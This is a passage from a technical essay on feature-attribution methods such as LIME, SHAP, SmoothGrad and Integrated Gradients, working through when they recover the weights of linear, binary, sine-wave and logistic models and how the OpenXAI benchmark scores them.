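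Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, calculated this difference for a slightly simplified LIME. They assumed normally distributed training data, with mean μᵢ for feature i and the same variance σ² for every feature. They also based an example's influence on its actual distance D from the input x, as exp(−D²/(2ν²)), and not on the number of differing bins. After this weighting, the sampled values of feature i follow a normal distribution with mean mᵢ and variance s², where

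mᵢ = (ν²μᵢ + σ²xᵢ)/(ν² + σ²) and s² = ν²σ²/(ν² + σ²).

(The theorem as printed gives the second expression for s, but the proof needs the square.) The centre mᵢ lies between the training mean and the input, and it moves towards the input as the bandwidth shrinks.

Let αᵢ be the probability that this distribution gives to the input's bin. Let θᵢ be s² times the density at the bin's upper edge minus the density at its lower edge. The average inside the bin is then mᵢ − θᵢ/αᵢ, and the average outside is mᵢ + θᵢ/(1 − αᵢ). Subtracting the second from the first and multiplying by wᵢ gives their Theorem 3.1:

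coefficient of feature i = −wᵢθᵢ / (αᵢ(1 − αᵢ)).

The theorem gives the value that each coefficient approaches as the number of examples grows. The factor multiplying wᵢ depends on the input, the bin edges and the bandwidth, so it generally differs between features.

Garreau and von Luxburg tried this on f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with ten features, eight of which the model ignores. At a bandwidth of 1, with 10,000 examples in each of 20 runs, the coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂ and zero for the others, apart from sampling noise. LIME found the right two features, with the right signs, but x₁ appears to matter almost three times as much as x₂ when their weights in the model are the same size. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients.

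### Switching a feature off

Changing only the bandwidth, to 0.53, made the coefficient of x₂ fall to zero. The coefficient of x₁ stayed nonzero, so the bandwidth wasn't simply too small for LIME to work.

The formula shows how this happens. The coefficient is zero when θᵢ is zero, which requires the density to be equal at the two edges of the bin. A normal density is symmetric, so its centre mᵢ must be at the bin's midpoint, which we can call cᵢ. Setting mᵢ = cᵢ and solving for the bandwidth gives

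ν² = σ²(xᵢ − cᵢ)/(cᵢ − μᵢ).

This has a solution only if the right side is positive, meaning that the input is further from the training mean than the midpoint is, on the same side. The outermost bins are safe because they have only one finite edge.

For a standard normal feature, one of the middle bins runs from 0 to about 0.67, with its midpoint near 0.34. If the input is at 0.5, the feature's coefficient is zero at a bandwidth of about 0.7. At smaller bandwidths, the coefficient has the opposite sign to the feature's weight in the model. Bandwidths of 0.6 and 0.8 would therefore give contradictory explanations of the same linear model.

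### Why the surrogate misses the prediction

The surrogate is also wrong about the prediction it is supposed to explain. At the input, every 0/1 feature is 1, so g predicts its intercept plus the sum of its coefficients. For a linear f, this prediction equals the output of f at the average sampled values inside the input's bins. The error is therefore the sum, over all features, of wᵢ times the difference between the bin average and xᵢ.

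The error is zero only if the input equals the bin averages or its differences from them happen to cancel. More examples don't remove the error, because they only make the bin averages more precise. In 100 repetitions of the ten-feature experiment, the errors clustered around a nonzero value, as the theory predicted.

### The default settings

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) extended the analysis to the software's default settings. With p bins, the coefficient of feature i is wᵢ(m − a), where m is the mean sampled value in the input's bin and a is the average of the means of the other p − 1 bins.

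The running example is f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ at the input (2, −1, 0). If the training values of each feature are spread evenly from −5 to 7, the four bins have midpoints of −3.5, −0.5, 2.5 and 5.5. The value x₁ = 2 falls in the third bin. The other three midpoints average 0.5, so the factor is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 and the coefficient is 3 × 2 = 6. The values of x₂ and x₃ both fall in the second bin, where the factor is −2.

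| Explanation of the same prediction | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Contributions, baseline (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Tabular LIME, four bins | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| Tabular LIME, five bins | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The training mean of each feature is 1, so the second row gives the contributions relative to an average input. With four bins, LIME's attributions resemble these contributions, except that LIME rounds each feature value to the middle of its bin and multiplies the resulting contribution by p/(p − 1), which is 4/3 here.

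With five bins, x₁ disappears from the explanation although it has the largest weight. Both x₁ and x₃ now fall in the middle bin, whose midpoint is the training mean. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect with a linear model with ten features and evenly spread training data. For an input near the centre of the data, going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

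The bins also cause jumps in the explanation. With four bins, there is an edge at 1. If x₁ goes from 0.9 to 1.1, the output rises by only 0.6, but the coefficient of x₁ changes from −6 to 6. If x₁ then goes from 1.1 to 3.9, the output rises by 8.4, but the explanation doesn't change.

The coefficients still correctly measure how much the average output differs between inputs in the same bin as the value being explained and inputs in the other bins. For a value in the middle bin of five, that difference is zero. But few people looking at a LIME chart would guess that the coefficients measure this. The comparison also isn't local, since it covers the whole range of the training data.

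### What the bandwidth does

With the default settings, the bandwidth has no effect on the explanation of a linear function. The switching-off at a bandwidth of 0.53 therefore doesn't carry over to the standard software, although changing the number of bins can cause the same problem. In their first paper, Garreau and von Luxburg expected actual distance to behave like the software's own measure, but the two differ in how the bandwidth affects the explanation.

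In the second paper, Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that the difference arises mainly because the first paper used the same sampling mean and variance in every bin. That seems wrong, since the bandwidth drops out of their new formula for any means and variances, including identical ones. The more likely cause is how LIME weights examples. By default, an example's weight depends only on its 0s and 1s, so all values inside a bin count equally and the bandwidth can't shift the bin's average. When the weight depends on actual distances, values closer to the input count more, so the average shifts with the bandwidth.

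For nonlinear functions, the bandwidth matters even with the default settings. On a kernel regression trained on wine data, one feature's coefficient changed sign as the bandwidth varied. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large bandwidths, at which the coefficients stabilize, and consider the default bandwidth large enough.

### Text and images

For text, LIME uses the words of the document as on/off features, so it doesn't need bins. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) studies models that are linear in a document's TF-IDF values. A word's TF-IDF value is the number of times it occurs in the document, multiplied by a factor that is larger for rarer words. The values are then rescaled so that the document's vector has length one.

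For such a model, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the word's weight times its TF-IDF value. The multiplier is above 1 because rescaling raises the values of the remaining words when LIME deletes some. Since the multiplier is roughly the same for every word, LIME gets the signs and the ranking of the contributions right. It can't give any information about words that aren't in the document, whatever their weights.

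The figure of 1.36 is rough. Mardaoui and Garreau derived it for an infinite bandwidth, where all altered documents count equally, and assumed that no single word dominates. It matches 3√(3/2) − 2√(4/3), which comes from putting the average share of deleted words into a square root. Averaging the square roots instead gives 3 × 4/3 − 2 × 6/5 = 1.6 for a long document. At the default bandwidth, documents with many deleted words count less, and the same calculation gives about 1.3. This may be why 1.36 fitted 100 runs at the default bandwidth so well, which surprised Mardaoui and Garreau.

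For images, LIME divides the picture into small regions of similar colour and switches each one on or off at random. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) showed in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that for a linear model, a region's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the pixel's weight times the difference between the pixel's value and its replacement value. The bandwidth again has no effect on the coefficients.

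They tested the formula on a handwritten digit, with black (zero) as the replacement and a model whose weights grew towards the lower right corner. A region in that corner contained only zero-valued pixels, so its coefficient was zero even though its weights were among the largest in the image. This is the same problem as with x₃ in the previous section, but for a whole region.

By default, however, LIME replaces a region with its own average colour rather than with black. If all the weights within a region are equal, its coefficient is then zero whatever the pixels are, because the pixels' differences from their average sum to zero. So a model that measured the average brightness of a picture would get a coefficient of zero for every region.

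### What survives, and what would fix the rest

In their second paper, Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that LIME recovers the important coefficients of a linear model and ignores features that the model doesn't use. The second conclusion is well supported. They prove that, apart from sampling noise, tabular LIME gives an unused feature a coefficient of zero for any bounded model, linear or not. This holds because LIME samples features independently, so if the model ignores a feature, its average output is the same for examples inside and outside that feature's bin.

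The first answer is too favorable to LIME. Each coefficient is the model's weight times a multiplier that differs between features and can be zero or negative. So a coefficient alone doesn't show the sign of the weight, and comparing two coefficients doesn't show which weight is larger. A coefficient can also be zero even when the model uses the feature, as in the five-bin example. LIME still satisfies the linearity axiom from the previous section, and in a linear model the coefficient of one feature doesn't depend on the weights of the others.

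As the number of bins grows, the coefficient approaches the feature's contribution relative to an average input. This removes the rounding and the large jumps but still doesn't recover the weights. The estimates also get noisier, because only one example in p falls in the input's bin for any given feature.

g can recover f's weights only if it receives the same numbers as f. C-LIME meets this condition and recovers a linear model exactly. The iml package also leaves out the binning step, while the localModel package keeps bins but chooses them separately for each input. Without bins, g can fit a linear f perfectly at any bandwidth, so least squares returns f's weights, or each weight times the feature's standard deviation if the software standardises the features first. The same condition is a quick check on newer variants of LIME. If a variant keeps the 0/1 bin features and changes only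 the number of examples or how much each one counts, its coefficients for a linear model will still be differences between bin averages.

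## On/off inputs and sine waves

Some models take only 0s and 1s as inputs, which might record whether a patient has a symptom or whether a word occurs in a document. LIME doesn't need bins for these models, and f and g can take the same inputs. For such data, Han and colleagues recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion, which all failed to recover a linear model on real-valued data. They rule out the gradient methods and C-LIME because these rely on continuous noise.

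### Gradients between 0 and 1

A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, but an on/off feature can't change by a tiny amount. If all three features of f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ are on/off, the model has only eight possible inputs. Gaussian noise would turn a 1 into something like 1.13, which isn't a value an on/off feature can have.

Software will usually compute a gradient anyway, by treating the formula as if it applied between 0 and 1. The result then depends on how someone wrote the formula. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, replacing 3x₁ with 3x₁² changes none of the eight outputs. But it changes the derivative from 3 to 6 at x₁ = 1 and from 3 to 0 at x₁ = 0.

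Integrated Gradients returns 3 for both versions when x₁ = 1, because it adds up the change between 0 and 1. But it can give different attributions to models that agree at every on/off input. For example, the term x₁(1 − x₁)x₂ is zero at every such input, yet adding it to the model shifts the attributions at (1, 1, 0) by −1/6 for x₁ and +1/6 for x₂.

So there is good reason to exclude gradients, even though Vanilla Gradients would return exactly (3, −2, 0.5) for the formula as first written. That result would be right only because the formula is a straight line between 0 and 1, which the eight outputs don't guarantee.

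### Features that are switched off

At the input (1, 1, 1), the recommendation works. Multiplying each feature by a random 0 or 1 can produce all eight inputs, and the perturbed input is identical to the noise, so the loss is the same whether it evaluates g at one or the other. That choice caused the trouble on real-valued data. LIME and KernelSHAP fit the outputs exactly with the weights (3, −2, 0.5). For occlusion, the original output is 1.5, and it becomes −1.5 without x₁, 3.5 without x₂, and 1 without x₃, so the drops are also 3, −2 and 0.5.

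Han and colleagues don't work through an input with a feature at 0. At (1, 1, 0), the noise can produce only four inputs:

| Perturbed input | Output of f |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The third feature is 0 in all of them, so its weight never affects an output. With the original loss, the three methods return (3, −2, 0). With the repaired loss, which evaluates g at the perturbed input, the third weight is undetermined, as it was for x₃ = 0 on real-valued data.

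Exact zeros may be rare in real-valued data, but they are common in on/off data. If every feature has a nonzero weight, keep-or-zero noise recovers the whole model only at the input with all features on. With 20 features, that is one input in about a million. The definition of model recovery doesn't specify whether a method must succeed at every input, so LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion pass if the tester may choose the input, but fail at inputs such as (1, 1, 0).

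The zero is partly deliberate. Lundberg and Lee require that a feature absent from the input get an attribution of zero, a property they call missingness. Ribeiro and colleagues build this into LIME by sampling only from the features that are present. Both choices make sense for finding which of the present features produced the output. But the model still depends on x₃, since flipping it changes the output of f at every input. In the study of Boolean functions, a variable counts as relevant if flipping it changes the output for at least one input, as in *Bounds on the Average Sensitivity of Nested Canalizing Functions* (2012).

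A different baseline brings the third feature back. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the SHAP value of feature i as wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and its average in the data. The feature now counts as present with the value 0, so missingness doesn't apply. If each feature is on in half of the data, the attributions at (1, 1, 0) are (1.5, −1, −0.25). Dividing each by the feature's distance from its average gives back (3, −2, 0.5). (The formula as printed also sets the base value to the model's intercept, which is 0 here. For the attributions to add up to the output of 1, the base value has to be the average output, 0.75.)

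### Flipping features in both directions

The more direct solution is to let the noise switch features on as well as off. Han and colleagues don't propose this, but their framework allows it because it lets any operation combine the input with the noise.

Each flip starts from (1, 1, 0), where the output is 1. Turning x₁ off lowers the output by 3, to −2, so x₁ has weight 3. Turning x₂ off raises it by 2, to 3, so x₂ has weight −2. Turning x₃ on raises it by 0.5, to 1.5, so x₃ has weight 0.5. A regression of the outputs on the perturbed inputs gives the same three weights.

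If each feature flips independently with a probability between 0 and 1, all eight inputs can occur, whatever the starting point. A flip probability of 0.1 keeps most perturbed inputs close to the original, so the explanation can stay local without losing any weights. A probability of 1 fails because it always produces the same input.

Ribeiro and colleagues seem to have had something like this in mind in their opening illustration. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. If fatigue is coded as 1 and its absence as 0, their sampling procedure could not have produced this explanation, because it never switches on an absent feature. It could have if "no fatigue" were itself a feature with the value 1, and switching it off meant giving the patient fatigue.

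That recoding swaps a feature's on and off values. In the running example, we could replace x₃ with a feature that is 1 when x₃ is off. The surrogate would then have coefficients of 3, −2 and −0.5, with an intercept of 0.5. The third coefficient changes sign because it now measures the effect of x₃ being off.

Flipping also works for models that aren't linear. Any function of n on/off features has a unique Fourier expansion, which *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) writes as a weighted sum of 2ⁿ simple functions, one for each subset of the features. Each of these functions is the product of (−1)^xᵢ over the features in its subset, so it is always 1 or −1. For our f, the expansion is

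0.75 − 1.5(−1)^x₁ + (−1)^x₂ − 0.25(−1)^x₃.

Each feature's coefficient is its weight times −1/2, and subsets of two or three features have coefficients of zero. A coefficient is the average, over all inputs, of f times the corresponding simple function. Noise that reaches every input therefore gives enough information to recover any function, including one with interactions between features.

### Features with several values

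Many features can take more than two values but aren't continuous, such as the number of children in a household or the letter at one position in a DNA sequence. Han and colleagues find none of the eight methods suitable for such data. Continuous noise produces values the features can't take, and methods that use on/off noise aren't guaranteed to recover the model. They advise users to design a new method within the framework, with noise that matches the feature's possible values.

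Whether on/off noise is adequate depends on the interpretable class. For a household with two children, the noise either keeps the 2 or replaces it with 0. If the number of children has a linear effect, the outputs at 0 and 2 are enough to determine the slope, provided the method uses the repaired loss. But if the class allows a separate effect for each number, and the model adds 0, 2, 1 or 5 for zero, one, two or three children, the noise gives no information about the effect of having one or three. A surrogate that subtracted 7 for one child would fit just as well.

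Han and colleagues also write that methods with discrete noise "do not exist". None of their eight methods uses it, but some earlier methods did. Two years before, Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, had replaced each word in a text with alternatives that a language model considered likely in context. They complained that deleting words often leaves ungrammatical text, and that gradient methods disregard the discrete distribution of language. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) compared a similar method with setting words to zero, and found that zeroing often gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to". Both replacement methods combine the effects of many replacements into one number for the original word, so they wouldn't recover a model with a separate effect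 for every word.

Geneticists use a method called in silico saturated mutagenesis, which changes one letter of a DNA sequence at a time, tries every alternative and records the change in the model's output. *CROTON*, a neural network that predicts the outcomes of CRISPR gene editing, takes sequences of 60 letters, so the method needs 180 altered sequences and produces a table of 4 × 60 scores. If the model adds up a separate effect for each letter at each position, this table and the original prediction are enough to predict the output for any sequence.

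The method still can't determine the effects themselves. Suppose the letters A, C, G and T add 3, 1, 0 and 0 at some position. Raising all four effects by 2 and lowering the intercept by 2 leaves every prediction the same, because exactly one of the four letters occupies the position. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* calls such changes gauge freedoms and points out that parameter differences due to them have no biological meaning, even in principle. Model recovery requires only that g* = f as functions, so for DNA a method can meet this requirement and still return different parameters from those in the model's code. This can't happen for a linear model on real-valued inputs, because different weights always give different functions.

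Gradients depend on this arbitrary choice. Models usually receive a DNA letter as four numbers, a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three, so the gradient in the example would be (3, 1, 0, 0) for one version of the code and (5, 3, 2, 2) for the other. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) studies this problem in neural networks. The four numbers always add up to 1 in real data, so training doesn't constrain what a network does when they add up to something else, and this can add a random component to the gradient.

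Their correction subtracts the average of the four derivatives at each position. Both versions of the example then become (2, 0, −1, −1). On simulated DNA with known important patterns, the correction consistently brought explanations from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients closer to the truth. The problem was common. At roughly 20 to 40 per cent of positions, the gradient pointed more than 30 degrees away from the region where the four numbers add up to 1.

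The correction solves only part of the problem. Requiring the numbers to add up to 1 still permits half an A and half a C, which no real sequence contains, although Majdandzic and colleagues describe the remaining component as supported by data. A network's output can curve between letters just as 3x₁² curves between 0 and 1, and subtracting an average doesn't straighten the curve. Saturated mutagenesis avoids both problems because it runs the model only on real letters.

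*Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2023) introduced SQUID, which approximates a genomic network with a simpler model in a region of sequence space that the user specifies. This is close to what Han and colleagues had advised for discrete data in their earlier framework.

### Sine waves

Han and colleagues' other example of failure involves real-valued inputs and a class of sine waves:

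g(x) = sin(w₁x₁) + … + sin(w_d x_d).

The explanation now consists of the frequencies w₁ to w_d. This modifies LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion, which normally fit linear functions, and assumes the repaired loss.

When a single feature has the value x = 1, keep-or-zero noise produces only the inputs 0 and 1. Every sine wave in the class is zero at 0, so only its value at 1, sin(w), gives information about the frequency w. Frequencies of 1 and 1 + 2π ≈ 7.28 both give sin(w) ≈ 0.84, because the faster wave completes one extra cycle between 0 and 1. The two functions agree at both perturbed inputs, so no loss that compares their outputs there can distinguish them.

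Han and colleagues state the condition for failure as |wᵢ| ≥ nπ/xᵢ, where n is an integer. They argue that the sine is then zero under every on/off perturbation, but this is true only if wᵢxᵢ is an integer multiple of π. For example, a frequency of 4 at x = 1 satisfies the inequality for n = 1, yet sin(4) is about −0.76. Recovery does fail for this frequency, but because a frequency of 4 + 2π gives the same sine.

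Frequencies below π aren't always recoverable, although the inequality with n = 1 also suggests they are. For example, 1 and π − 1 ≈ 2.14 are both below π and have the same sine. If the class contains all frequencies, none of them can be recovered from on/off noise, because adding 2π to a frequency always gives another that fits. To make recovery possible at x = 1, we would have to limit the whole class, not just f, to frequencies between −π/2 and π/2, where no two have the same sine.

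Adding noise levels rules out some false matches, but not all. If the noise can also halve the input, the fit includes x = 0.5, where frequencies of 1 and 1 + 2π give about 0.48 and −0.48, so the fit can distinguish them. But 1 + 4π still matches 1 at all three inputs, an effect engineers call aliasing. A finer grid of inputs moves the false matches to higher frequencies without eliminating them. This supports Han and colleagues' more general remark that discrete noise can't recover models with high-frequency components.

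They also cite the sine waves as the reason on/off noise is inadequate for discrete data, but this argument depends on the choice of frequencies. If x can only be a whole number, frequencies of 1 and 1 + 2π give the same output at every input, so they are the same function and returning either one counts as recovery. The frequencies 1 and π − 1 are a better example, because they agree at 0 and 1 but give about 0.91 and −0.91 at x = 2.

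Gaussian noise at any level σ above zero solves the problem for real-valued inputs. Two sine waves that agree on any interval, however short, agree everywhere, and their slopes at zero are their frequencies, so the frequencies must be equal. But the frequencies can still be hard to tell apart when σ is small. Around x = 1, the expected squared error between sine waves with frequencies 1 and 1 + 2π is about 0.16 at σ = 0.1 but only 0.001 at σ = 0.01. At the lower noise level, an optimiser could easily stop at the wrong frequency.

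If σ is exactly zero, a gradient-matching fit has only the derivative at x = 1 to go on, which is w cos(w). For a frequency of 1 this is about 0.54, and frequencies of about 0.716 and 4.825 give the same value. (The derivative does distinguish 1 from 1 + 2π, for which it is about 3.9.)

| Perturbations around x = 1 | What the fit depends on | Other frequencies that fit as well as 1 |
|---|---|---|
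| Keep or set to zero | sin(w) | π − 1, 1 + 2π and others |
| Keep, halve or set to zero | sin(w) and sin(w/2) | 1 + 4π and others |
| Gaussian noise, σ above zero | The whole curve | None |
| Derivative at x = 1 only | w cos(w) | 0.716, 4.825 and others |

Linear surrogates give Vanilla Gradients as σ shrinks to zero. With sine waves, the result depends on whether the fit comes before or after taking the limit. Fitting first gives a frequency of 1 at every σ, so the limit is also 1. Taking the limit first leaves only a single derivative to fit, so the fit is ambiguous.

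The fitted frequency also differs from the average gradient, which SmoothGrad returns. For f(x) = sin(x), the average gradient around x = 1 is e^(−σ²/2) cos(1), or about 0.54 at σ = 0.1, while the best-fitting sine wave has a frequency of 1. Running SmoothGrad from a standard library therefore doesn't recover a sine wave. That would require new code that fits frequencies.

### The general condition

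In both examples, f belongs to G and squared error is a valid loss, but recovery fails because the perturbations don't distinguish f from other members of G. The condition that would rule this out is that, for every g in G,

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)] = 0 implies g(x) = f(x) for every x in the domain.

Statisticians call this kind of property identifiability. It requires a valid loss and enough different perturbed inputs that any two members of G that agree on all of them agree everywhere. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) repeats the definition of a valid loss when it presents the framework, but a valid loss alone doesn't guarantee recovery. Han and colleagues add the condition that the perturbations span the input domain. This is sufficient but stricter than necessary for sine waves, which need only perturbations from a short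 interval.

Because f has zero error on every perturbation, it doesn't matter how often each one occurs, as long as it can occur. LIME and KernelSHAP can both produce every pattern of 0s and 1s, so with the same class and loss, they both pass or both fail the recovery check, even though their kernels differ.

Occlusion produces fewer patterns than LIME or KernelSHAP, which matters when the class includes products of features. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022) considers such classes for on/off inputs, where the user chooses which terms count as readable and can include products such as x₁x₂x₃x₄. At (1, 1, 1), the functions x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂ both fall by 1 when either x₁ or x₂ is set to zero, and neither changes when x₃ is, so occlusion can't distinguish them. Given the same class, LIME and KernelSHAP would recover either function, because their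 perturbations include the unchanged input, where the first equals 1 and the second equals 2.

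## Logistic regression

Logistic regression is the standard linear model for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It computes a linear score z = w·x + b and turns it into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The score equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 0.9 has log-odds of about 2.2.

An attribution method can explain either the log-odds or the probability. The log-odds are linear in the features, so the earlier results for linear models apply, and Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return w. The probability is a nonlinear function of the log-odds, and when a method explains it, the result of the recovery check depends on how the tester measures agreement.

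### The right direction and the wrong size

The derivative of the probability p with respect to z is e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))². This equals p(1 − p), because p is 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and 1 − p is e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z)). By the chain rule, the derivative of p with respect to feature i is p(1 − p)wᵢ.

A logistic regression with weights w = (2, −1) and no intercept has log-odds of 1 at the input (1, 1). The probability p is about 0.731, so p(1 − p) is about 0.197 and the gradient of p with respect to the input is (0.393, −0.197). At (5, 1), the log-odds are 9, the probability is 0.9999, and the gradient is (0.0002, −0.0001). The model has the same weights at both inputs, but the gradient explanation at (5, 1) is about 1,600 times smaller.

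The small numbers are accurate, because raising x₁ by one always adds 2 to the log-odds but at (5, 1) moves the probability only from 0.99988 to 0.99998. A reader who knows p can recover the weights by dividing the small numbers by p(1 − p), unless the software has rounded p to 1.

Cosine distance depends only on direction, so the gradient of the probability matches w perfectly at both inputs, with a distance of zero. The L1 distance is 2.41 at (1, 1) and 3.00 at (5, 1), and an all-zero explanation would also score 3. The gradient equals p(1 − p) times w, and p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, so the gradient is at most a quarter the size of the weights and fails an L1 test at every input.

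The table shows the results of six methods at (5, 1). Methods that require a baseline use zero, and SmoothGrad uses noise with σ = 1. Each distance is between a method's explanation of the probability and the weights (2, −1).

| Method | Log-odds explained | Probability explained | L1 distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | (2, −1) | (0.0002, −0.0001) | 3.00 | 0 |
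| SmoothGrad | (2, −1) | (0.0026, −0.0013) | 3.00 | 0 |
| Gradient × Input | (10, −1) | (0.0012, −0.0001) | 3.00 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | (10, −1) | (0.555, −0.056) | 2.39 | 0.07 |
| KernelSHAP | (10, −1) | (0.615, −0.116) | 2.27 | 0.04 |
| Occlusion | (10, −1) | (0.731, −0.0001) | 2.27 | 0.11 |

When the methods are applied to the log-odds, they give the same two answers as before, the weights or the contributions. When they are applied to the probability, hardly any two give the same attributions. SmoothGrad's attributions still point in the direction of the weights, but they are about ten times as large as the plain gradient because some of the noisy copies of the input land where the probability curve is steeper. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients keep the 10 to −1 ratio of the contributions.

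Occlusion and KernelSHAP do not recover even that ratio. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the log-odds from 9 to −1 and the probability from almost 1 to 0.27. Setting x₂ to zero raises the log-odds to 10, but the probability barely changes because it is already almost 1. Occlusion therefore gives x₁ more than 9,000 times the attribution of x₂.

L1 distance is misleading here. It puts Occlusion and KernelSHAP closest to the weights and Vanilla Gradients furthest away only because their attributions are larger.

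### Which surrogate could match

A linear function of the features can take any value, but a probability stays between 0 and 1, so no linear surrogate equals p. When the method explains the probability, f therefore lies outside the interpretable class G, and the definition of model recovery doesn't apply. A linear fit can only approximate p near one input, and its slope changes with the amount of noise, as it did with SmoothGrad. If the method explains the log-odds instead, f is in G.

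One could also keep the probability and change the surrogate to a logistic function. Gaussian noise would then be enough to recover w, but a single gradient would not, for the same reason as with the sine waves. At (1, 1), for example, weights of about (4.4, −2.2) give the same probability gradient as (2, −1). The former predict a probability of 0.90 and the latter 0.73, so comparing the outputs as well would show which weights are correct.

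### The home-loan experiment

Han and colleagues repeated their recovery experiment with a logistic regression trained on HELOC, a dataset of applications for home equity lines of credit that FICO, the credit-scoring company, released for a competition on explainable machine learning. The dataset has 9,871 applicants and, by their count, 24 continuous features, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The model predicts whether an applicant avoided falling 90 days behind on payments. Its test accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.75 for each of three neural networks. This modest accuracy doesn't affect the check, which tests only whether the explanation matches the model.

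They ran the same seven methods and comparisons as on the life-expectancy data and report similar results, with only SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients recovering the model.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju don't specify in their paper or in the instructions published with their code whether they explained the log-odds or the probability. The L1 results suggest the log-odds, since gradients of the probability would have been far from the weights.

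The comparison may instead be with "f's gradients", as the main text describes it, although the caption for the HELOC results refers to f's weights. The two are the same for the log-odds but differ for the probability, where a comparison with f's gradients would be circular for Vanilla Gradients. That method is by definition the gradient of f, so it would pass on any differentiable model.

### OpenXAI

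*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) turned the comparison with known coefficients into a public benchmark, an open-source toolkit with leaderboards. It covers six attribution methods and eight datasets, seven real and one synthetic, with a trained logistic regression and a trained neural network for each dataset. For the logistic regressions, the correct explanation is the model's coefficients. (Chirag Agarwal, the first author, also worked on the C-LIME paper, whose first author was Sushant Agarwal.)

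Six metrics measure agreement with the coefficients. Feature agreement is the share of the top K features that the explanation and the coefficients have in common. Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to be in the same position, sign agreement requires it to have the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. OpenXAI summarises these four over all values of K. The other two metrics, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare the order of all the features.

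None of the six depends on the size of the attributions, so they are even more lenient than cosine distance. Occlusion's attributions in the table above, (0.731, −0.0001), have the right order and signs, so they would get a perfect score on all six.

These are four of the scores for the HELOC logistic regression, averaged over 1,000 test applicants:

| Method | Rank correlation | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement |
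|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.910 | 0.682 | 0.910 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.195 | 0.029 | 0.195 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.291 | 0.205 | 0.029 | 0.205 |
| Random numbers | 0.002 | 0.149 | 0.046 | 0.076 |

SHAP and Gradient × Input did worse than random numbers at putting features in the right position. We would expect this from comparing contributions with weights, and it doesn't mean either method malfunctioned.

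The perfect scores don't show that the gradients equalled the coefficients either. OpenXAI also measures stability, which is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If it had explained the log-odds, the gradient would have been the same at every input, so the explanation would not have changed. But the reported stability scores for Vanilla Gradients on logistic regressions show clear changes. OpenXAI must therefore have explained a curved output, presumably the probability, for which the gradients are at most a quarter of the coefficients, so the explanations that scored 1.000 would have failed an L1 test.

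Han and colleagues list Integrated Gradients among the methods that fail, so its score here seems odd at first. On a logistic regression with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input differ only by a common multiplier, so any metric based on order should give them the same score. OpenXAI probably left out the final multiplication by the input, a fix that Han and colleagues recommend. LIME's scores are also much closer to the weights than on/off switching would produce, so OpenXAI probably ran a version closer to C-LIME. These differences in implementation would explain how a method with the same name can pass in one paper and fail in another.

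OpenXAI has two further metrics that don't use the coefficients. One adds a little Gaussian noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the predicted probability moves. On HELOC, the probability moved by 0.076 for the three gradient methods and LIME, 0.046 for Gradient × Input and 0.045 for SHAP. This isn't independent confirmation, though, because adding noise favours methods that rank by weight, as it did in Han and colleagues' tests.

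### Are coefficients the right answer key?

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, object to scoring LIME and SHAP against raw coefficients. They call the comparison inappropriate because neither method produces coefficients on the model's own scale, and they convert the methods' outputs before comparing them. They criticize two 2020 papers for using raw coefficients from linear regressions, and one of those papers shares an author with OpenXAI.

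Even without bins, LIME standardises each feature by subtracting its mean μᵢ and dividing by its standard deviation σᵢ. Undoing this requires dividing each coefficient θᵢ by σᵢ and subtracting the sum of μᵢθᵢ/σᵢ from the intercept. SHAP reports contributions relative to an average prediction, so Carmichael and Scheirer add back each feature's average contribution. They also multiply LIME's rescaled coefficients by the feature values, so that both methods' contributions are on the scale wᵢxᵢ.

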